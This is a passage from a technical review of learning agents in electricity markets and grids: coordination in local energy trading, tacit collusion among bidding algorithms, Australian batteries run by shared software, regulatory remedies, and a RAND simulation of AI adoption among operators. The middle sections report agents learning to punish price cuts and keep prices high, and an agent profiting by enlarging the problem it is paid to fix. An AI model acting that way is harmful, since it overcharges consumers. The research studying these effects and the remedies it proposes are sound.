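| Share of energy traded locally | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The CTDE agents failed in the same way as the homes that all respond to one congestion warning. Salazar-Peña and colleagues report that several agents discharged their batteries at once to cover an apparent shortage and produced a surplus of up to 222 kWh. The shared indicators showed each agent the shortage but not which others would respond. The decentralised agents did not overshoot in this way, but the two groups used different learning algorithms, so the training scheme may not be the reason.

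The decentralised agents imported power steadily and never had a surplus. Salazar-Peña and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the network operator can easily plan for a predictable import. It becomes a drawback when many neighbourhoods do the same, because their steady imports add up, whereas independent fluctuations would partly cancel. A hundred such neighbourhoods would import about 5,800 kWh per hour on average, compared with 450 kWh under central control.

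The paper also reports how training time grows with up to 34 agents. Decentralised APPO took 52 minutes with 2 agents and 149 minutes with 34. Training larger groups is therefore feasible, but the paper gives no coordination results for them.

### Did the cooperation emerge?

Salazar-Peña and colleagues wrote the goal of balancing the grid into the reward several times, so it did not emerge. Agents get a higher reward for reducing imbalance, a further bonus for their contribution to the system and a penalty for relying on the network operator. Even the "fully decentralised" training needs a central calculation of each agent's contribution.

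The agents may still have learned by themselves how to achieve that goal. The decentralised agents traded mostly in small clusters that nobody had assigned them to, which is a plausible example of emergent behaviour. Salazar-Peña and colleagues explain the clusters as an attempt to avoid congestion between electrically distant agents. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, partly because the paper's text and table give different network locations for some agents.

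Salazar-Peña and colleagues conclude that the shared signals are sufficient for coordination. Their own SAC results contradict this as a general claim, because decentralised SAC agents had the same signals and reward but achieved almost nothing. At most, the signals are sufficient with a suitable learning algorithm.

The signals may not be necessary. The agents observe the time of day, the network operator's prices follow a fixed daily profile, and the participants complement one another, with the solar farm producing most at midday and the shopping centre consuming most in the afternoon and evening. An agent could therefore do well by learning what to do at each time of day. A correlation between the signals and the agents' actions would not show that the agents use the signals, since both change with the time of day.

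Salazar-Peña and colleagues report no runs without the signals or without the cooperation bonus. Four versions of the same experiment would separate the two:

| | Reward for own profit only | Reward with cooperation terms |
|---|---|---|
| Own data and prices only | basic comparison | effect of the reward |
| System-wide indicators added | effect of the signals | the published design |

If the agents balanced the grid with the indicators and a reward for profit alone, that would be strong evidence that cooperation had emerged. If they did equally well with the cooperation terms but without the indicators, the indicators would be unnecessary. Giving trained agents the indicators from a different day would also help, because agents that use them should then perform worse, while agents that follow a timetable should hardly change. Repeating the test with 34 similar homes would remove the natural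 differences that make coordination easier among the eight original participants.

The clearest emergent behaviour in the published results is that the decentralised agents bought about 60% of their energy from the network operator, despite a penalty for trading with it. They used only 9.0% of their available flexibility, compared with 23.3% under central control, and tended to keep their batteries charged in reserve. The average local price was 2.3 times as high as under central control. Salazar-Peña and colleagues suggest that buyers bid more because they were unsure of supply, though sellers that learn to bid for profit can also push prices up.

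## Generators that learn to bid: competition and tacit collusion

In the neighbourhood energy market described in the previous section, sellers that learned to bid for profit may have helped push prices up. Generators in a wholesale electricity market bid only for profit, and cooperation among them can harm everyone who buys power.

In a typical wholesale market, each generator offers power at prices it chooses. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers until supply meets demand, and pays every accepted generator the price of the most expensive accepted offer. A generator too small to influence that price does best by offering its power at cost, because a higher offer only risks losing a profitable sale. But a few large generators that bid in the same market every few minutes may find more profitable strategies.

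### Two generators and a price cap

Suppose two generators can each supply 100 MW at a cost of 20 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Demand is always 100 MW, and the market caps the price at 60. If the generators compete, they undercut each other until the price falls to 20 and neither makes a profit. If both offer their power at 60 and share the market, each sells 50 MW and makes a profit of $50\times(60-20)=2{,}000$ an hour.

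A generator that offers its power at just under 60 sells all 100 MW and earns nearly 4,000. Suppose its rival then offers power at cost for ever after, so that neither earns anything again. With a discount factor $\delta$ per round, restraint pays if

$$\frac{2{,}000}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 4{,}000,\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad \delta\ge\tfrac12 .$$

Milder punishments also work. If the rival returns to 60 after two rounds of punishment, restraint is more profitable at discount factors above about 0.62. One round of punishment is not quite enough, because the undercutter gains nearly 2,000 immediately and loses 2,000 later. Power station owners' discount factors easily exceed these thresholds. In a market that clears every five minutes, an interest rate of 10% a year corresponds to about 0.999999 per round.

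This is tacit collusion, since the generators never have to agree on anything, but a high price alone does not prove it. If demand rises to 150 MW, neither generator can meet it alone, so the operator must buy at least 50 MW from each. A generator can then offer its power at 60, let its rival undercut it and still earn 2,000. This is *structural market power*, which requires neither memory nor punishment. A congested line can have the same effect by cutting a town off from cheaper generators elsewhere.

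### Algorithms that punish a price cut

The current debate about learning agents and collusion goes back largely to an experiment that did not involve electricity. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms selling similar but not identical products. Each firm used Q-learning, with a discount factor of 0.95, to choose among 15 prices based on both firms' prices in the previous round. The algorithms learned independently, without a central critic or messages.

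Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the *profit gain*

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm after training, $\pi^N$ the profit if the firms compete in a single round, and $\pi^M$ the profit if they set prices together like a monopoly. Competition gives 0% and full collusion 100%. The algorithms reached between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they explored.

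| Set-up | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% |
| Two firms, demand varies at random | 70% to 80% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, discount factor cut to 0.35 | 16% |

To find out why neither firm undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained algorithm to lower its price for one round and watched the other's response. Both algorithms had been charging 1.78, with a production cost of 1. The other algorithm cut its price to about 1.54 in the next round, regardless of the size of the original cut. In most cases, both prices returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. The original cut lowered the first firm's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

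After a small price cut, both algorithms priced below the reduced price before their prices recovered. This makes sense as punishment, but it is hard to explain if prices simply drift back to a resting point after a disturbance. Algorithms without memory, which cannot punish, learned to price almost competitively.

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also finds Q-learning algorithms that punish price cuts. The most successful ones learned *win-stay, lose-shift*, a rule known from research on the prisoner's dilemma that repeats the last choice if it went well and changes it if it went badly. After one firm undercuts, its rival switches to the low price. Both then do badly, so they return to the high price together.

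Two features of the 2020 experiment limit what it implies for power markets. The algorithms could see each other's exact prices, while a generator might see only the market price and its own sales. They also took about 850,000 rounds to train in a typical setting, or about eight years of five-minute rounds, although prices began to rise much earlier. A generating company would therefore probably train its agent in a simulator, and it is unclear whether an agent that learned to collude with simulated rivals would also collude with real ones.

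### High prices by mistake

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, extended the question to electricity by simulating a market in which a few agents operate batteries. Each agent learns independently, with a simple algorithm, to buy and sell stored energy, and observes only past market prices and its own payoffs. The agents quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, but Abada and Lambin argue that the cause could be poor exploration rather than a sophisticated strategy.

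The two-generator market shows how this can happen. Suppose each generator can offer either 60 or 50. Each earns 2,000 if both offer 60, and 1,500 if both offer 50. If only one offers 50, it sells all 100 MW and earns 3,000, while its rival earns nothing. Now suppose an agent tried 50 only early in training, when its rival was also offering 50. It still estimates that offering 50 earns 1,500. Because both generators have recently offered 60, it estimates that offering 60 earns 2,000, so it stays at 60.

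If the agent uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 and ignores future rewards, it has to try bidding 50 four times against a rival bidding 60 before its estimate for that bid exceeds 2,000. The estimate rises from 1,500 to 1,650, 1,785, 1,907 and 2,016. If exploration stops after three attempts, the price stays at the cap because the agents have not learned that undercutting pays, not because either is deterring the other from doing it.

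Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, offer further evidence for this explanation and conclude that more sophisticated algorithms might increase competition. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, describe a different mistake, in which sellers test different prices but ignore their competitors. When these tests give clear signals, long-run prices can rise as high as the monopoly level. Such a seller can underestimate how many customers it would lose by raising its price, for example if its rivals happened to raise theirs at the same time.

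Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They pointed to an earlier simulation in which algorithms restricted output even more when they had no memory and no regard for the future, which suggests a failure to learn. Their own algorithms did much better. In about half of the sessions, neither algorithm could have earned more against the other's final strategy, and the average loss from imperfect choices was about 0.2%. But Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues later accepted, in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), that learning algorithms sometimes arrive at high prices even in markets where collusion is impossible by design.

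Several tests can help to separate the explanations. In the first two, the other agents keep their trained policies.

| Test | Reward and punishment | Poor exploration | Structural market power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force one agent to undercut | rivals lower their offers for a while, then return | no systematic response | no systematic response |
| Follow the undercutter's profit | rises, then falls below its old level | rises and stays up | does not rise |
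| Retrain without memory or foresight | prices fall | prices can stay high | prices stay high |
| Retrain with more exploration | prices can stay high | prices fall | prices stay high |

The explanations have different consequences for regulators. If the agents punish undercutting, no firm can gain by leaving the arrangement, and better algorithms may make it more stable. Regulators then have to change the market or the information agents receive. If the agents have explored too little, a firm with better software can profit by undercutting them, so high prices may disappear as the technology improves. Until then, a regulator could supervise how agents learn. Structural market power would remain even if people made all the bids.

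### Four generators on a congested grid

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, applied versions of the first three tests to a simulated wholesale market. Four generators with capacities of 35 to 42 MW serve a network of seven buses. Each bus has its own price, which reflects line congestion, and the price cap is €4,000 per MWh. The agents use MATD3, one of the algorithms from the solar inverter benchmark. Each agent chooses how steeply its offer price rises above its true cost as its output increases. It receives data on its own output, its own profit and the prices at all buses, but not on the other generators' offers.

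The study trained the agents in 18 versions of this market, combining three levels of demand, three levels of cost differences between generators, and active or inactive line limits. It compared prices with those that would result if every generator offered its power at cost, but not with monopoly prices. Demand does not respond to price, so only the cap would limit what a monopolist could charge.

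Markups over the competitive price were modest without line limits and much larger with them, especially when demand was high and the generators had similar costs. This fits with structural market power. Any three of the four generators could supply even the highest demand of 96 MW, so no single generator is essential without congestion, but line limits can make a particular one indispensable.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then tested the three cases that looked most suitable for detecting collusion, all with line limits. First, they used an optimiser to find one generator's most profitable offers against its rivals' latest offers. Next, they retrained the agents with very little memory and very little weight on future rewards. Finally, they had all the generators take turns choosing their most profitable offer, as they would if cooperation had broken down.

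| Case | Do rivals punish undercutting? | Does punishment disappear without memory and foresight? | Does competition bring a short-term gain, then lower profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | yes | yes | yes |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | yes, two of three rivals | yes | yes |
| Medium demand, large cost differences | no | no punishment to begin with | no |

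In the two low-demand cases, when a generator undercut its rivals, they temporarily lowered their offers and its profit fell. In one of these cases, a generator left the punishment to the other two and so avoided the cost of taking part. Retraining the agents without memory and foresight removed the punishment but did not consistently lower their offers. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that structural market power also supports the high prices in these two cases.

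Imperfect learning probably contributed to the third case, which they attribute to structural market power alone. The undercutting generator kept its extra profit in that case, so its original strategy had been less profitable than undercutting.

The study shows that strategies consistent with tacit collusion can emerge in a model of an electricity market, but not how common they are. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou selected suspicious cases and do not report how much the results varied between training runs. The agents exchanged no messages in operation, but they trained with critics that could use joint information about the market. Real competitors that shared such information during training would hardly be acting independently.

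The choice of learning settings can also decide whether simulated generators compete. Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing long-term electricity market design for ambitious decarbonization targets*, review one study in which a higher discount factor raised generators' profits above the theoretical equilibrium, and another in which independent learners reached a competitive outcome after an extensive search for suitable settings. In their own model of the Italian market, where companies use independent PPO to decide which power stations to build, Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues searched for settings that produced competitive outcomes. This is reasonable for comparing market designs, but such a model cannot then show that learning agents would compete by themselves.

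### Profit from making a problem worse

A learning agent can also harm a market without cooperation from its rivals. Network operators use local reactive-power markets to buy help with voltage control. In a simulation of such a market by Wolgast, Veith and Nieße (2021), a participant learned to profit by increasing the need for the service it was paid to provide. *ANALYSE* (2023), which presents software that uses learning agents to study weaknesses in energy systems, notes that earlier research found these markets vulnerable to profit-driven attacks and market power.

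A market that pays participants to correct a problem has a flawed incentive if some of them can influence the size of the problem, because those participants may earn more when it grows. The general remedy is to base payment on a benchmark that participants cannot influence, so that nobody earns money for undoing harm they caused. Simulated agents can help designers find such flaws before the market opens.

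### Batteries that spare their rivals in Australia

There appears to be no documented case of learning agents causing tacit collusion in a real electricity market. The closest evidence comes from Australia's National Electricity Market, where software prepares and submits the offers of many large batteries. The working paper *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) examines whether batteries with different owners but the same software supplier compete with one another. Its data run from April 2025 to February 2026 and link 42 batteries to 11 suppliers. Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic control two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier is known.

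Batteries with the same supplier made similar offers, but this alone is weak evidence of collusion. If their software uses the same forecast of a shortage, they will all save energy for later and raise their offers, even if each is run only for its own owner's profit.

Eschenbaum therefore looked for profitable sales that batteries had passed up. He estimated the value of each battery's stored energy for later use, moved some of its unsold capacity to a lower price and recalculated the market result. Suppose one extra megawatt for an hour would earn the owner \$20 but lower the market price by \$0.10 per MWh. If other owners' batteries with the same software are selling 250 MW, they lose \$25. An owner interested only in its own profit would make the sale. Passing it up makes sense if the bidder gives the other owners' profits a weight $\lambda$ with

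$$20-\lambda\times 25\le 0,\qquad\text{so}\quad\lambda\ge 0.8 .$$

With a weight of 0, each owner acts only in its own interest, and with a weight of 1, the software treats all its clients' batteries as if they had one owner.

For the evening peak, Eschenbaum estimated a weight of at least 0.75, and often close to 1, when one supplier controlled about 30% to 70% of the battery capacity with offers near the market price. Below 30%, he found no such effect. Above 70%, a single owner usually held most of the supplier's capacity, which left too few cases to test. He estimated the cost to consumers at about \$5.5 million a year.

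To check whether any group of batteries would give the same result, Eschenbaum formed 500 artificial groups with different suppliers but similar numbers and capacities. None explained the missed sales as well as the real groups did. The pattern was strongest in offers submitted within 15 minutes of delivery, so it is unlikely that the sales looked profitable only in hindsight.

An unobserved cost, such as battery wear, could be another explanation. For Tesla's software, this cost would have to be at least \$16 per MWh, which is more than the uncertainty of about \$11 in the estimated value of stored energy. The evidence against Fluence is weaker, because a cost of \$8 would be enough in one of the four ranges of market share.

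Even if the effect is real, it does not show that agents learned to collude by trial and error. The study measures how batteries behave but cannot observe how the software decides. According to *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a staff paper by the Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the market's rules, Mosaic forecasts prices with machine learning and then calculates the best offers. Fluence says its technology is fundamentally different from the pricing algorithms the paper cites. A common supplier may be a simpler route to high prices than learned punishment, because one program can take several competitors' profits into account.

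### Remedies

AEMC staff consider the Australian market vulnerable to tacit collusion because its ten largest companies produced nearly 80% of its electricity in 2023, consumers respond little to wholesale prices, and generators receive detailed market data. Generators also interact more often because the market moved from 48 to 288 trading intervals a day in 2021. The staff discuss several remedies but do not test them. The two-generator market gives a rough idea of what some of them can achieve.

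A lower **price cap** limits the harm from collusion. If the cap falls from 60 to 40, each generator earns 1,000 from sharing the market instead of 2,000. But the gain from undercutting also halves, so generators still do better by not undercutting if their discount factor is at least one half. AEMC staff expect a cap to make collusion harder to sustain, but in this example it doesn't. They also cite research on American credit cards, where companies' rates tended to move towards a legal ceiling, so a cap can give sellers a price to coordinate on.

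**Advance contracts** weaken the incentive to collude. Suppose each generator has already sold 40 of its 50 MW at a fixed price. A higher market price benefits it only on the remaining 10 MW, so collusion is worth 400 an hour instead of 2,000. Undercutting still brings an immediate gain of nearly 2,000, so colluding is more profitable only if the generator's discount factor is at least about 0.83. A patient owner's discount factor is still far higher than that. AEMC staff add that the protection fades as contracts expire, because new ones will reflect the higher market price.

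**More competition** also makes collusion harder to sustain. With four generators, each earns 1,000 from sharing the market but can still make nearly 4,000 by undercutting, so the threshold rises to 0.75. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the profit gain fell from 85% with two firms to 56% with four. More transmission capacity can also bring in competitors. In Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's simulations, removing the line limits left only modest markups. AEMC staff think the most effective measures are those that promote competitive markets, such as lower barriers for new generators.

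**Publishing less data** makes it harder for agents to detect and punish undercutting, although a generator that suddenly sells nothing still knows at once that its rival has undercut it. The July 2024 AEMC paper warned against publishing information that could reveal a competitor's ability to store electricity. The market began publishing more data about batteries' state of charge in July 2025, before WattClarity's *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper ‘Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion’* (2025) reported the paper's release that September. Eschenbaum found that batteries with the same software moved more closely together after the change. They also made better use of their stored energy, so withholding the data again would risk losing that benefit.

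**Limits on bidding** are another option. Generators in Australia can revise the quantities they offer until shortly before delivery, and regulators could restrict when and why they do so. However, small batteries may need to revise their offers often as conditions change.

Changing how agents learn has had mixed results in simulations. Removing memory or foresight made the algorithms of Calvano and colleagues almost competitive, but it did not consistently lower the offers of Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's generators. Abada and Lambin report that a regulator may be able to achieve good outcomes by requiring agents to learn separately or by intervening while they learn. To do either, the regulator would need access to the training process. More exploration also costs a company money, because its agent has to make offers with lower expected profits.

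Monitoring is difficult because there are so many bids. Participants in the Australian market submitted more than a million in October 2021 alone. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission in response to the AER's consultation paper* calls on the Australian Energy Regulator to monitor the risk of implicit collusion through AI bidding. Eschenbaum's test shows that public data can reveal suspicious behaviour after the event if the regulator can recalculate the market result accurately.

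Even then, proof of high prices may not be enough for legal action. Competition law usually targets agreements, and AEMC staff cite a legal argument that Australian law does not prohibit algorithmic collusion in the electricity market. Regulators could at least record who supplies each participant's bidding software. About 83% of the profits that the Australian batteries appeared to protect belonged to other owners, and an analysis of ownership alone would treat those owners as independent competitors.

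## A simulated grid in which more and more operators use AI

The Australian batteries with shared software seemed to compete less with one another only once their supplier controlled about 30% of the competing capacity. An effect like this can go unnoticed while few operators use a technology. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects by gradually increasing the number of AI users in a simulated grid. Their study, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation.

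In the main experiment, "AI" means only that an operator can choose any of its possible actions, while other operators can choose only actions close to their current one. None of the simulated operators uses reinforcement learning.

### Generators, load aggregators and a common penalty

The model comes from Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization With Resiliency Against Network Anomaly*. It has 15 generators, which choose their output, and 15 *load aggregators*, companies that manage flexible consumption for many customers and choose how many loads to serve. Their payoffs are

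$$u_i = -(\alpha_iP_i^2+\beta_iP_i)-\lambda|M|\quad\text{(generator)},\qquad u_i=\frac{\eta}{1+e^{-(P_i-P_i^{\text{in}})}}-\lambda|M|\quad\text{(aggregator)}.$$

$P_i$ is the power that operator $i$ generates or consumes, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ determine a generator's costs. An aggregator's benefit rises with its consumption, most steeply around its baseline need $P_i^{\text{in}}$, but never exceeds $\eta$. $M$ is the imbalance between total demand, including line losses, and total generation. Every operator pays the penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of imbalance, whoever caused it.

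This is a *potential game*, a game in which every player's gain from changing its own action equals the change in one common function. Here that function is

$$\phi=\sum\text{benefits}-\sum\text{costs}-\lambda|M|.$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 100 and the grid is 10 MW short. A generator adds 5 MW at a cost of 10 per MW. Its costs rise by 50 and its penalty falls by 500, so it gains 450. No other operator's costs or benefits change, so $\phi$ also rises by 450.

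*A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks* (2015) explains why engineers like such games. If each player has a finite number of actions and the players improve their payoffs one at a time, they always reach a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can gain by changing only its own action. Every improvement raises $\phi$, so the players can never return to an earlier combination of actions.

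The equilibrium they reach may still be poor. The *price of anarchy* measures how much is lost when everyone acts in their own interest. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) give an example in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, with two households that want to run an appliance at the same time. If both do, each pays \$500. If one waits until the other half of the day, their combined cost falls from \$1,000 to \$800, but the one that waits pays \$550, so neither waits. The price of anarchy is usually the ratio of the two combined costs, here 1.25, but Tapia and colleagues use the term for the difference, here \$200.

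In the grid game, the joint action with the highest $\phi$ is an equilibrium, because no single operator can raise $\phi$ further. Losses therefore arise only if the operators end up at a joint action with a lower $\phi$.

### How the operators choose

At each step, the distribution system operator, which only passes on information, picks one operator at random. If that operator's communication link is down, it keeps its previous action. Otherwise it works out the payoff of each available action, given what the others last did, and chooses action $a$ with probability

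$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{T u_i(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{T u_i(a')}}.$$

This rule is a *softmax*. At $T=0$, every action is equally likely, and as $T$ increases, the operator becomes more likely to choose the best action. Some randomness is useful because it can free the operators from a poor equilibrium. According to *Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024), this is the only learning rule known to lead to the best equilibrium in potential games.

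In the original model, every operator can choose any of its actions. Tapia and colleagues kept this freedom for AI-enabled operators but restricted operators without AI to small changes, reasoning that people may be cautious or unable to evaluate every option. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps at each level of adoption. With 30 operators, each gets about 33 turns in a run.

They also tested three other advantages of AI separately: more frequent turns, half the risk of losing communication, and a higher $T$.

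### What happened as adoption grew

The table shows how $\phi$ developed. Higher values are better, and the best possible value is near zero.

| Operators that can choose any action | Result |
|---|---|
| None | stable at about −970,000 |
| One generator and one aggregator | slow rise to about −15,000 |
| Three of each | faster rise to about −16,000, fairly stable |
| Six generators only, or six aggregators only | slow rise |
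| Six, ten or twelve of each | faster still, but more and more runs fall towards about −4.5 million |
| All (the original model) | some runs stay near zero, but most that start to fall end at about −4.5 million |

Once a run of the original model reached −4.5 million, it never recovered. The other three advantages did not cause a similar collapse. In those tests, $\phi$ rose quickly to a stable level, as it did when no operator had a free choice.

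It is unclear how much adoption the simulated grid can tolerate. The paper attributes the fast, stable rise to three AI-enabled operators of each type in its list of results, but to six of each in its discussion of the same graph. Three is more likely because it matches the order of the graphs, and six may be the total. The paper also does not state how many runs collapsed at each level.

Tapia and colleagues attribute the collapse to rare mistakes. An operator with a free choice occasionally picks a very bad action, and the next operator may be unable to make up for it or may make a mistake of its own. Operators restricted to small changes can make only small mistakes, so they act as a buffer. In a later article for general readers, RAND instead attributes the collapse to operators without AI struggling to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. The simulation does not model this difficulty,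 since restricted operators know the exact payoff of every action open to them.

The original model, which does not distinguish between AI and people, already collapses in this implementation (last row of the table). Tapia and colleagues therefore made an unstable grid more stable by restricting most of its operators, rather than adding AI to a stable grid. The instability returned as they lifted the restrictions.

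The collapse is a failure to agree on a workable schedule, not a blackout, because operators in the model carry out their plans only after the procedure has finished. Wang, Du and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 3,000 and $\eta$ to 15. With those values, all 15 aggregators together can gain at most 225, so a $\phi$ of −4.5 million would be almost entirely penalty, for an imbalance of about 1,500 units of power. A real grid could not run with that imbalance for more than moments.

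### Does a wider choice lead to worse decisions?

With a softmax, it can. Suppose $T=1$, the best action has a payoff of 0 and $m$ other actions each have a payoff of −5. The probability of a bad choice is

$$\frac{m\,e^{-5}}{1+m\,e^{-5}},$$

which is 1.3% for $m=2$ and 40% for $m=100$. Each bad action is as unlikely as before relative to the best one, but there are many more of them. An operator can compensate by choosing more sharply. Raising $T$ to about 1.8 brings the probability for $m=100$ back to 1.3%. Maddux and colleagues derive a similar relationship for whole games, in which the necessary sharpness grows with the logarithm of the number of joint actions.

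However, some bad actions in the grid game are worse than others, because the penalty grows with the imbalance. Suppose the payoff is −5 for an action one step from the best, −10 for two steps, and so on. If the available actions then extend fifty steps on either side of the best instead of one, the probability of a bad choice rises only from 1.33% to 1.34%.

A wider range of actions matters much more if the operators hardly distinguish between good and bad ones. If each step away from the best action lowers the payoff by only 0.05, an operator with fifty steps on either side ends up more than ten steps from the best action 56% of the time. The outcome therefore depends on $T$ and $\lambda$, and the working paper does not report the values it used.

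The original theory also makes the collapse hard to explain. Wang, Du and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the probability of each joint action is proportional to $e^{T\phi}$. If thirty operators have 100 actions each, there are $10^{60}$ joint actions. Even if nearly all of them had a $\phi$ as low as −4.5 million, they would together be more likely than a single one with a $\phi$ of −15,000 only if $T$ were below about 0.00003. The operators would then be choosing almost at random, since with $\lambda=3{,}000$ an action that adds 10 units of imbalance would be about 40% as likely as the best one.

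A thousand steps may be too few for this long-run result to apply. Maddux and colleagues show that the time to reach the best equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players. Slow convergence could explain why some runs never reach the good state, but not why others reach it and then leave it permanently.

Tapia and colleagues suggest that the poor state may be the game's Nash equilibrium. That is unlikely if its low value comes from imbalance. Suppose generation falls 1,500 units short in the poor state and hardly at all in the good one. At least one operator must then be generating less, or consuming more, than in the good state. If it alone switched to its action from the good state, the shortage would shrink and its payoff would rise. (This leaves out small changes in line losses and assumes that one operator cannot overshoot by more than the shortage itself.)

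Their other suggestion, that the poor state results from starting conditions, parameters or their implementation of the algorithm, is more plausible. They could not fully reproduce the original results. They found a stable level far from zero, as they say the original study did, but also a much better one near zero that the original did not show.

The level of −970,000 may also be partly due to the choice rule. *From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that when players can reach only some of their actions at each step, the plain softmax rule is not guaranteed to settle on the best outcome. A variant that compares the current action with one alternative at a time restores that guarantee. Some generators also have forbidden ranges of output, which an operator that moves in small steps may be unable to cross.

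### Would trained agents do the same?

Trained agents need not keep making random mistakes, because although they explore during training, in operation they can always take the action they rate highest. Tapia and colleagues expect that algorithms based on stochastic gradients, the usual way to train neural networks, may do better. They also tested wider choice and sharper choice separately, so the study does not show what happens when AI-enabled operators have both. Testing wider choice alone is an odd way to model AI, because it assumes an operator that can evaluate every option but still picks among them as carelessly as before.

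Trained agents make other mistakes, which can be more persistent. The solar inverters that pulled the winter voltage down were acting on what they had learned, and would do the same again in similar conditions.

Only one operator acts at a time in the simulation, so it also leaves out the most common coordination problem in the earlier cases, which is that agents acting at the same time can overcorrect together. The batteries trained on their own meter readings did this, and scaling down every battery's action helped. Limits on actions may therefore help trained agents too, even if those agents never choose at random.

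### What Tapia and colleagues recommend

Tapia and colleagues advise regulators and energy companies to limit the actions AI can take, use it in less critical positions, and require human oversight and other safeguards. They present their findings as suggestive because they tested one algorithm on one model, which leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures. RAND had not put the paper through formal peer review.

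The case for limiting actions is mixed even within the simulation. Restricting every operator prevented the collapse but left $\phi$ at −970,000, far below the −15,000 the grid reached when just one generator and one aggregator could choose freely. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a wider but still limited range might do better, though they did not test one. The simulation offers no direct evidence for human oversight, because the operators without AI only make smaller changes and do not supervise anyone.

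### Partial adoption in other studies

Other studies show that the effects of adoption depend on how the rest of the system responds. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) simulated 100 German households and varied the share with an electric car that charges when power is cheapest. If the cars do not affect the wholesale price, they create a new peak in local demand once more than 5% to 10% of households have such a car. At 50%, the peak is 260% higher than without these cars, even after allowing for the growth in total consumption. If charging across the country raises the price in the cheap hours, the cars' charging spreads out and the increase is only 5%.

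This could also prevent much of the peak described in an earlier section, where a hundred cars charge behind one transformer. But Hirth's result assumes that electricity retailers predict their customers' response correctly and that adoption is similar everywhere. The national price hardly reacts to one neighbourhood where people buy electric cars early, so a new peak can still occur there. The cars in this study follow an optimiser and do not learn.

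The costs and benefits of partial adoption can also fall on different people. Perera and colleagues studied households of which only some use a learning agent to schedule their appliances. The agents get an extra reward for cooperating when their own costs and the group's are both below average. In a simplified game, two households that run their appliances at the same time each pay 1. If one moves its appliances to another time, it pays 1.5 and the other pays nothing, so taking turns costs each an average of 0.75. Suppose an adopter offers to take turns by moving first, then copies the other household's last choice. If the other household never moves, the adopter pays 0.5 extra once and the other saves 1.

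Perera and colleagues find that partial adoption can reduce total costs and that adopters are not systematically worse off. Under some conditions, however, households without an agent gain more than those with one, which weakens the incentive to adopt.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found a similar difference in road traffic. The experiment put people and language-model agents in the same groups and had them choose between roads. As the share of agents rose, traffic became more uneven and people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, journeys averaged 80 minutes for the agents and 44 minutes for the people. As in the RAND simulation, participants who behaved differently limited the damage, but here the mistakes came from agents reasoning alike, not from random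 choice.

Research on mixed controllers in power grids is at an early stage. Krishnan (2026), in *Impact Assessment of Heterogeneous Grid Support Functions in Smart Inverter Deployments*, calls the effects of using different inverter control modes on the same network largely unexamined, and that study covers only conventional modes. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) compares learned policies for households that both produce and consume power with two fixed rules, but all households in a given test follow the same policy or rule. The learned policy needed 3.23 kWh of thermal generation per episode, compared with 3.81 kWh for the rule that considers only the current price. The other rule, which follows renewable output, gave households the highest average reward.

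No published study appears to have gradually replaced conventional controllers with trained agents on one grid. The solar inverter benchmark would suit such a test. Researchers could start with droop control on all 22 inverters of the 141-bus network and replace it with trained agents one inverter at a time. They would need to compare agents trained only alongside other agents with agents trained alongside droop control, because the first group would be operating alongside a type of controller absent from their training until the last inverter was replaced.

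## Failed, deceived and unprepared agents

A trained agent that shares a network with droop-controlled inverters may never have been trained alongside them. Broken equipment, false measurements and unusual weather can be just as unfamiliar. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Mao and colleagues, tests how trained teams cope with such disturbances on tasks that include the solar inverter benchmark.

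### Withstanding a fault and recovering from it

Li and colleagues distinguish two properties. *Robustness* is how well agents perform while a disturbance lasts. *Resilience* is how well they perform once it is over, starting from the state it left behind:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge t_u}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

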